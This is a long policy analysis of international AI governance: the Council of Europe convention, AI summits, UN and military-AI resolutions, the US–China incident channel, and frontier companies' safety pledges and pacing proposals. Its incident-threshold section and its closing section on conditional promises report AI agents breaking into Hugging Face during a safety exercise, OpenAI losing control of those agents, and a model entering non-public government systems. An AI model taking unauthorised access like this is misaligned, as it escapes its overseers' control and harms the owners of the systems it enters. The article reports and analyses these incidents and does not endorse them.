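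Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, reproduced by the Swedish legal site Lagen.nu, is a compromise. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but for other companies they need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how they will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main duties to companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its existing AI Act, so its declaration adds few duties for companies in Europe. Covington's *International CoE convention on AI what to expect after its signature* (2024) notes that the convention prescribes no specific penalties and that the United States had no federal AI law to carry it out.

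The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. It excludes national defence altogether. The Council of Europe's founding statute places defence outside the organisation's work, so no mandate for this committee could have covered military AI. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available to users, so a frontier model could be largely exempt during training, when some of the most serious risks may first appear.

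Campaign groups had little chance to resist these exemptions. In early 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to potential parties, reportedly at the request of the United States, which did not want its positions made public. Civil society organisations could still comment as observers in plenary meetings. Irish Tech News reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, praised the drafting as "open and inclusive", but that describes the plenary better than the drafting group. Governments may have compromised more easily in private, but they excluded the groups most likely to defend the treaty in national parliaments later.

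The talks took about two years and involved trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026). Governments began signing the treaty in September 2024. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a period of three months after the fifth ratification (LexBlog). Even if four more countries had ratified it the next day, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

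EU approval was slow but not very controversial. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified on 15 May 2026 on behalf of all 27 of its members. This counts as a single ratification, and it does not count toward the three required from Council of Europe member states. Those must come from the 19 Council of Europe countries outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

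Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh's work, mentions parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries, and new national rules as possible reasons the other signatories have not ratified. It also suggests that governments are wary of the conference of parties, which would begin to interpret the convention and monitor how they carry it out. Signing alone lets a government show support for human rights in AI while taking on only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. However, two years is not an unusually long wait for ratification, and several signatories may be waiting for others.

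The exemptions for companies may have been meant to secure American membership, but the United States has so far only signed the treaty. The exemptions probably did not cause the delay, since a stricter treaty would have been harder to approve. But the parties accepted a weaker text in return for American participation that depended on a later government, and the administration changed four months after the signing.

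### Who could carry out a US–China agreement?

Neither the United States nor China clearly has an agency able to do what an agreement on frontier AI would require, though negotiators could write a mandate that assumes both do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026 before the two governments' new dialogue, attributes this to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who can test advanced models have little power over companies, and the officials who have that power lack the expertise.

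| Task | United States, July 2026 | China, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by voluntary arrangement with companies; nuclear and intelligence agencies for some risks | Several research institutes, but no agency clearly in charge of frontier risks |
| Speak for the state | The treasury secretary leads, and several agencies have competing claims | The foreign ministry, which can't direct the main regulators |
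| Require information from companies | No general federal power over frontier models | The Cyberspace Administration can require security assessments |

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it can't stop them from releasing a model. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily.

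An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary, classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Commerce Department has used export rules to bar foreign nationals from one Anthropic model, so the government can restrict who uses a model even though it has no general power to require tests.

China's Cyberspace Administration has more legal power. It runs a registration system for generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But it is mainly responsible for online content, data and algorithms, so the information it collects may be of little use for judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Unlike CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions. Some of its members test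 models, but the association does not.

Different kinds of ministries speak for each state, which is just as awkward. The Chinese foreign ministry can agree to principles, but it lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission or the military. Party commissions and senior leaders such as Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, have influence over those bodies, but foreign negotiators may rarely meet such leaders. The US Treasury has the president's confidence but little experience of AI. Putnam warned that if each agency sets the position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. An American position assembled from the separate demands of the Treasury, the National Security Agency and Commerce would run that risk.

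Asia Society argues that the institutions are one reason talks may achieve little even when leaders want results, though it doesn't claim that better bureaucracy would overcome mistrust. It cites a 2024 dialogue in Geneva that diplomats and White House staff ran without enough technical expertise. The dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed, but the new president's different priorities could explain this equally well. Leaders who badly wanted an agreement could also create the missing agencies fairly quickly. The argument is most convincing for tasks that need continuing technical work, such as comparing test results.

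### Terms that do not need matching institutions

Some commitments, such as a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions, require only that each government can control its own conduct. Others specify a result and let each party decide which agency will deliver it. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments completed five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires each party to name a contact point and report accidents that could affect other countries, but it does not require parties to have similar nuclear regulators. The shock of Chernobyl explains much of that speed, but the simple terms also made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to sign.

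An AI mandate could call for notification of this kind, common definitions of serious incidents, or an exchange of the test methods each side already uses. The US government could pass on what companies tell it voluntarily, while China could draw on compulsory filings. The reports would not be equally complete. Like the national reports on mercury, they would include only what each government knew and chose to disclose, so a notification duty is a poor basis for limits that each side must be able to verify.

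For joint evaluations, recognition of each other's test results, and inspections of companies, both sides would have to name a body with technical staff, access to the models and authority to share what it learns. If the mandate requires these activities immediately, one government may have to promise powers its legislature has never granted. The parties could instead set a date by which each must name such a body and describe its powers, and postpone the duties that depend on these bodies until both have done so.

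## What mandates have governments given their AI talks so far?

Governments have held four main sets of talks on AI since 2023, besides those on autonomous weapons and the Council of Europe's convention. None of the four has a mandate to write a treaty.

| Talks | Subject | Task | Participants | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | First frontier risks, later also access, jobs, energy and growth | Set by each host | 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023; 88 countries and organisations in 2026 | Voluntary declarations |
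| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Civilian AI only | Assess research and discuss governance | 40 experts; all UN members | Panel appointed, first Dialogue session in July 2026 |
| Military AI | Responsible use by armed forces | Agree on principles and hold exchanges | 85 countries at A Coruña; all UN members in the General Assembly | 35 signatories; two non-binding resolutions |
| United States and China | "Risks and benefits" of AI | "Exchange views" and warn of incidents | Two governments | Channel agreed, reporting threshold undefined |

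### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no standing mandate. Each host chooses the agenda and leads the drafting of the closing statement, so the subject has changed only when the host changed.

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and mostly limited it to frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories agreed to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, but left each country to write its own policies. The declaration covered a fairly precise subject, but its duties were light enough for rivals to accept.

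The agenda began to widen at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, when the hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety. The leaders who had backed the Bletchley text were still in office in London and Washington. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul. China attended but did not sign.

France and India chaired the third AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement listed six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting jobs, and coordinating international governance. Safety was only part of one priority. About sixty countries and organisations signed, including China, India and the EU, but the United States and Britain did not.

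The two governments had almost opposite complaints. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", so adding more on security might have satisfied Britain. The American vice-president, JD Vance, did not go through the text in his speech, but he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States might have been satisfied with a statement that said less about governance.

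Britain's explanation is credible because a few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some critics suspected that Britain was really following the United States, but the British government denied this.

India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was at least as broad. Its declaration had seven themes, including training workers, saving energy, scientific research and wider access to computing power. Yet 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China.

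The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 but signed in New Delhi in 2026. A broad agenda alone doesn't seem to explain the refusals, since the New Delhi agenda was broad too. A change of government can't explain the whole pattern either, because the Trump administration and Britain's Labour government were in office both times.

The wording of the New Delhi declaration may explain more about why the United States could sign it. The declaration presented its initiatives as voluntary and stressed respect for national sovereignty, so an American delegation could sign it even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

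US relations with India, the host, may also have mattered. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, during the summit, so the US government had a reason to make the event a success. One statement per summit is too little evidence to separate the effect of the wording from that of diplomacy.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsements tripled, while frontier risks went from the main subject to a small part of the agenda. But work continued on the scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments had supported at Bletchley, and a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. A narrow first meeting can apparently start work that continues after later hosts lose interest in the original subject.

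### A civilian mandate at the UN

In September 2024 UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and produce an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore report that a safeguard often fails, but cannot tell governments to require a better one.

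The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Its first session was in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Under the mandate, the two co-chairs are to summarise the discussion, so the Geneva session could fulfil its purpose without participants agreeing on anything. The resolution also gives the co-chairs the harder task of later consulting governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

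Both bodies cover only the non-military domain. Excluding military uses probably made the resolution easier to adopt without a vote, since no government had to worry that the panel would examine its armed forces. It also avoided duplicating the disarmament talks.

But AI is hard to divide in this way. A company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army, and the model's ability to find weaknesses in software is useful to both criminals and military units. The panel can study that ability and its civilian consequences, but not what happens when an army uses it. The exclusion also prevents one kind of issue linkage, because governments in the Dialogue can't offer restraint in military AI in return for, say, access to computing power.

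Even with this cautious mandate, the panel lost the support of the United States. When the 40 experts came up for the General Assembly's approval in February 2026, the American delegation called for a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. American officials called the panel an overreach by the UN.

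The same administration had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier. A government can evidently let a mandate pass and then oppose the steps needed to carry it out, much as Pakistan did at the Conference on Disarmament in 2009.

### The A Coruña declaration

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

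The third summit was in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. By Reuters' count, 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration is not legally binding. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It also asks governments to share information about their oversight where national security allows.

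The text's greater precision may explain why fewer governments signed. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also mentioned tension between the United States and Europe. Several governments may have been reluctant to sign without the United States, whatever the text's wording.

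These explanations are hard to separate because the text and the politics changed at the same time. China's behaviour fits the first somewhat better, since it accepted the general text in The Hague and refused the more detailed ones in Seoul and A Coruña. The United States, by contrast, accepted the detailed Seoul text under President Biden and refused the next one under President Trump.

### Two votes on military AI in December 2025

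Two months before A Coruña, the General Assembly voted on a general text about military AI and on a specific demand about nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the votes.

| Resolution | What it asks for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | Informal exchanges in Geneva about a report by the Secretary-General | 167 | 5 | 5 |
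| AI in nuclear command | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The specific demand had 49 fewer supporters. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against both texts. Argentina, Britain, the Central African Republic and France also voted against the nuclear one. Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons therefore voted against it, all but China, India and Pakistan.

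The contrast shows that wide support for talking about military AI does not reliably predict support for a particular rule. A vague text also does not win over every opponent. The United States and Russia rejected the first resolution even though it only asked governments to share their views. The wording probably does not explain the US vote, because the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, before its change of government.

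But the votes don't show how many governments the second text's precision put off, because that text also brought in nuclear weapons. On the same day, 119 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, with 45 against and 12 abstentions. Almost the same number voted for the demand for human control. The AI text also referred to the "total elimination of nuclear weapons", which nuclear-armed states and their allies often resist. Many governments may have voted as they usually do on nuclear disarmament.

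The votes on weapons in space that day had a similar pattern. A general resolution on preventing an arms race passed by 177 votes to 2, with one abstention. A more specific one, on not being the first to place weapons in space, passed by 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions. But that resolution urged work on a draft treaty introduced by China and Russia, so some opponents may have objected to those two sponsors more than to the wording.

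Governments could vote against the nuclear AI resolution and still support human control. Britain, France and the United States had said publicly in 2022 that humans would stay in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The resolution also covered command and communications systems, which gather warnings and carry messages as well as supporting those decisions. A government could promise that a person will always make the decision to launch, yet still want to use AI to sort radar data without the UN telling it how.

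Isolating the effect of precision would require the same sponsors to propose a general and an exact version of the same demand. The Assembly seldom votes on such pairs. Its separate votes on individual paragraphs are probably the closest substitute because they show which words lose support.

### The United States and China

The first official AI talks between the United States and China had a broad subject and no specific task. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

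Biden and Xi reached one agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They issued a single sentence, without arranging inspections or further talks. The commitment required little of either government, because neither had a declared plan to hand that decision to a machine. Their agreement on something so narrow doesn't show that a narrower agenda would have kept the Geneva talks going.

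Trump and Xi returned to the subject at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, AI competed for attention with larger disputes. *China Economy* (2026), a CNBC report on the visit, notes that the Chinese account put Taiwan first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a lot of back-and-forth" over whether Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The summits in Beijing and Washington together produced new trade and investment bodies and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

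Officials prepared the AI agreement in September alongside economic consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel. After Xi's visit, the White House announced the channel and a dialogue that would next meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

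The new mandate is a little more exact than the one for Geneva, because it includes something to build as well as a subject to discuss. It also limits the result, at least for the Americans. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios's warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China publicly emphasised developing the technology, calling the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

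### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Reuters reported that Beijing had said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it.

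In November, Bessent spoke in New York about a dialogue on superintelligence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept to its own term and reported that he had described a dialogue on artificial intelligence (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

The difference in names may be harmless. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and both governments say the talks cover risks and benefits. Each government can present the same talks at home under the name it prefers.

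The term "superintelligence" (SI) could still cause trouble if the parties put it in a rule. Researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people at almost everything. If an "SI incident" had to involve such a system, a government could argue that today's models are exempt. If the term covered all AI, the channel might include minor incidents such as a faulty delivery robot. The parties could avoid this dispute by listing the incidents that count and leaving the name of the technology out of the definition.

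### Which incidents would they report?

The White House fact sheet does not define "incident." Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but each government decides for itself what threatens its security. By mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

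Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested several possible thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

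The choice of threshold affects which incidents are covered. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo's threshold could cover this incident because the agents entered an American company's systems without permission. Chan's might not, because the break-in did not cause anything like a hospital closure.

In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Neither the United States nor China was the victim, so Triolo's threshold would not cover this incident if the servers were in Australia. China might still want to know that an American model had entered a foreign government's system, because a Chinese government system could be next.

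A low threshold would produce many alerts and could make each government reveal weaknesses in its leading companies. A high threshold would avoid these problems, but an alert might come too late. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An early warning would be most useful in such a case, but a government that doesn't yet know the cause has the most reason to delay it.

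The governments may have left the threshold open because they disagree, or because they agreed on the channel only days before announcing it. If they ran out of time, technical staff could set it later. If they disagree about what they are willing to reveal, the channel could exist for years without either side using it for anything important. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report incidents.

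### What happened in November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. The Treasury released the prepared text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly report serious incidents involving its models.

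China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these American expectations. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

VOA reported that the next round would probably be held around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour and discussed AI, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The September announcement did not specify who had to attend, so either government could claim to have met the deadline.

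Xi and Trump agreed on general aims. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for both countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

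Trump did not say what those mechanisms would be. The Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz) quotes him as favouring safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

Bessent later described a more specific agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and, in the same sentence, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

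The first version could cover a drone choosing a single target. The last version might require only that a person approve the start of a campaign in which drones then choose thousands of targets. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe a person who can cancel an attack or one who only watches it. China could accept the narrow version without changing its position on autonomous weapons.

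None of these versions appears in a written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten understanding might restrain two leaders who value their relationship, but their officials have no text to apply, and other governments can't tell what either side promised. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House published its wording.

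Other disputes could affect the dialogue. In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The September mandate did not link chips to incident reporting, so the governments could keep working on incident reporting while they disputed chip controls. But nothing in the mandate prevented China from suspending the talks in protest. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi planned to discuss its future in Miami in mid-December.

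## What changes when AI companies are the parties?

Companies can limit frontier AI sooner than governments can, because they train the models themselves and don't need a legislature's consent. But they can drop a promise quickly, and competition law may stop them from agreeing on the limits that would cost them most. By December 2026 the leading developers had made several joint commitments, but none limited how fast a company could improve its models.

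### How company talks differ from state talks

Only states and some international organisations can join a treaty. A company's safety pledge is usually a statement of its own policy, which it can change without notice. The United States, by contrast, had to give six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty. A pledge may have some legal force, because American regulators can act against a company that misleads its customers, but a rival developer would find it hard to enforce the pledge.

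Competition law is a bigger difference. Oil-producing states openly agree on how much to pump, but oil companies that did the same could face prosecution. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint commitment to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

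Directors also have duties to shareholders. American courts usually defer to a board that can give a business reason for caution, such as avoiding a disaster that would ruin the company. That reason is harder to give if most of the benefit goes to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects a cautious board but doesn't require caution, because only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance.

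| Type of control | Example | Who can change a safety pledge | Main risk to other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | Nvidia | Directors elected by shareholders | Investors object to the cost |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Directors with a duty to weigh the public benefit | Outsiders can't enforce that duty |
| Founder control | Meta, xAI | In practice, the founder | One person changes his mind |
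| State influence | Chinese developers | Managers, under pressure from officials | The state overrides the company |

The two public benefit corporations have further safeguards. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. But both companies need very large investments, and Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft registration to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

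Governments can also override what a company has promised. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of American export controls. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company under such pressure might break a pledge it wanted to keep, much like a government that cannot get a treaty through its legislature.

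### The terms of the main efforts

| Effort | Main terms | Who joined | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | 16 companies at first | Mostly the companies themselves | No agreed penalty |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI | More than 1,200 employees | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
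| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies and among governments | Anthropic and OpenAI, on evaluators only | Evaluators chosen by each company | Evaluators may report it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies | Auditors chosen by each company | The company fixes the problem |

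Companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the first of these commitments at the Seoul summit. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below that level. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and several missed the deadline. Each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise and accept very different risks. At the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but wanted governments to enforce transparency about the frameworks.

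Employees signed the letter of 28 July 2026 as individuals. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked Washington to support work with other countries on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Someone who opposed slowing down that year could still sign, because signing meant supporting only the means to slow down later. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

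On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that, as a first step, each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His summary of the plan gave no figure for the rate of progress or unit for measuring it.

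Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised controls to ensure, among other things, that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also promised an internal team to test those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to receive the reports.

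Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord includes no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could therefore let evaluators work in its offices for months while another hired a consultancy to read its documents, and both could say they had complied. The Accord attracted more companies than Amodei's evaluator pledge partly because it required less of them. Trump's involvement also helped, since none of the six companies would have wanted to miss his ceremony.

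### Did OpenAI match the pledge because it was specific?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He also agreed in general terms that companies needed to pace frontier development, but did not propose a limit. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment for his company. These responses fit the idea that a precise term is easier to accept, because a rival can see exactly what it has to match.

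But the two steps differ in more than precision. A company that hosts evaluators gives up some office space and staff time and accepts some embarrassment, while one that slows down could lose its lead. A company can also invite evaluators on its own, but it needs other companies to coordinate on pace. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. So OpenAI might have matched only the first step even if the second had been just as precise.

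Precise proposals for slowing down have also existed for years. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer stop certain work whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The leading developers have not adopted the scheme, so vague wording is probably not the main obstacle.

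The evaluator pledge was also less precise than it looked, because "employee-like access" doesn't settle who decides what evaluators may publish. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the evaluators would reveal trade secrets.

Anthropic reached terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, by 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question these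 in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism.

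### Why companies make conditional promises

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

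Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act and that it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Critics saw the change as the end of the company's most important promise. Both views can be right, because the promise was a poor one if keeping it would have made things worse, but outsiders had relied on it.

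Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose companies G and H each choose whether to slow down or race for a year. The table gives invented values for each combination of choices, with G's value first.

| | H slows | H races |
|---|---|---|
| G slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| G races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

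Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing together to racing together. If G promised to slow unconditionally and H raced, G would get 0. Cheating becomes less attractive if each promises to slow only while the other does. Suppose G races in secret and H starts racing as soon as it finds out. If H finds out after three months, G gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 1 for the rest, or 1.75 in total, which is less than the 3 it would have got by keeping its promise. If H takes ten months, G gets 3.5 and does better by cheating. With these values, H has to find out within eight months for cheating to leave G no better off, or sooner if G can keep the lead it gained.

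Evaluators could provide this early warning, but only if rivals learn what they find. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and this is much of what an evaluator would need to judge a company's pace. METR could perhaps publish a conclusion without the figures behind it, but a rival would then have to trust METR's judgement.

Others must also be able to check the condition. Anthropic itself would largely judge whether it had a "significant lead", and few outsiders could contradict it. A policy under which only the leader pauses also gives a company a safety reason to get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's strategy of racing to lead on safety also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

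Companies sometimes pause training without waiting for rivals. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training. But OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so it had an immediate reason to stop regardless of what its competitors did. A company would find it harder to sustain a pause alone if the aim were to prevent a future risk.

### What competition law allows

If two companies each promise to slow down on condition that the other does, their agreement may violate the Sherman Act. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they allege an unlawful agreement to slow AI development and cite Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and other executives' public support for it. The subscribers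 may well lose, because publicly supporting a proposal is not the same as making an agreement. But the case gives companies a reason to keep any statement about pace vague, since an exact figure would be stronger evidence against them.

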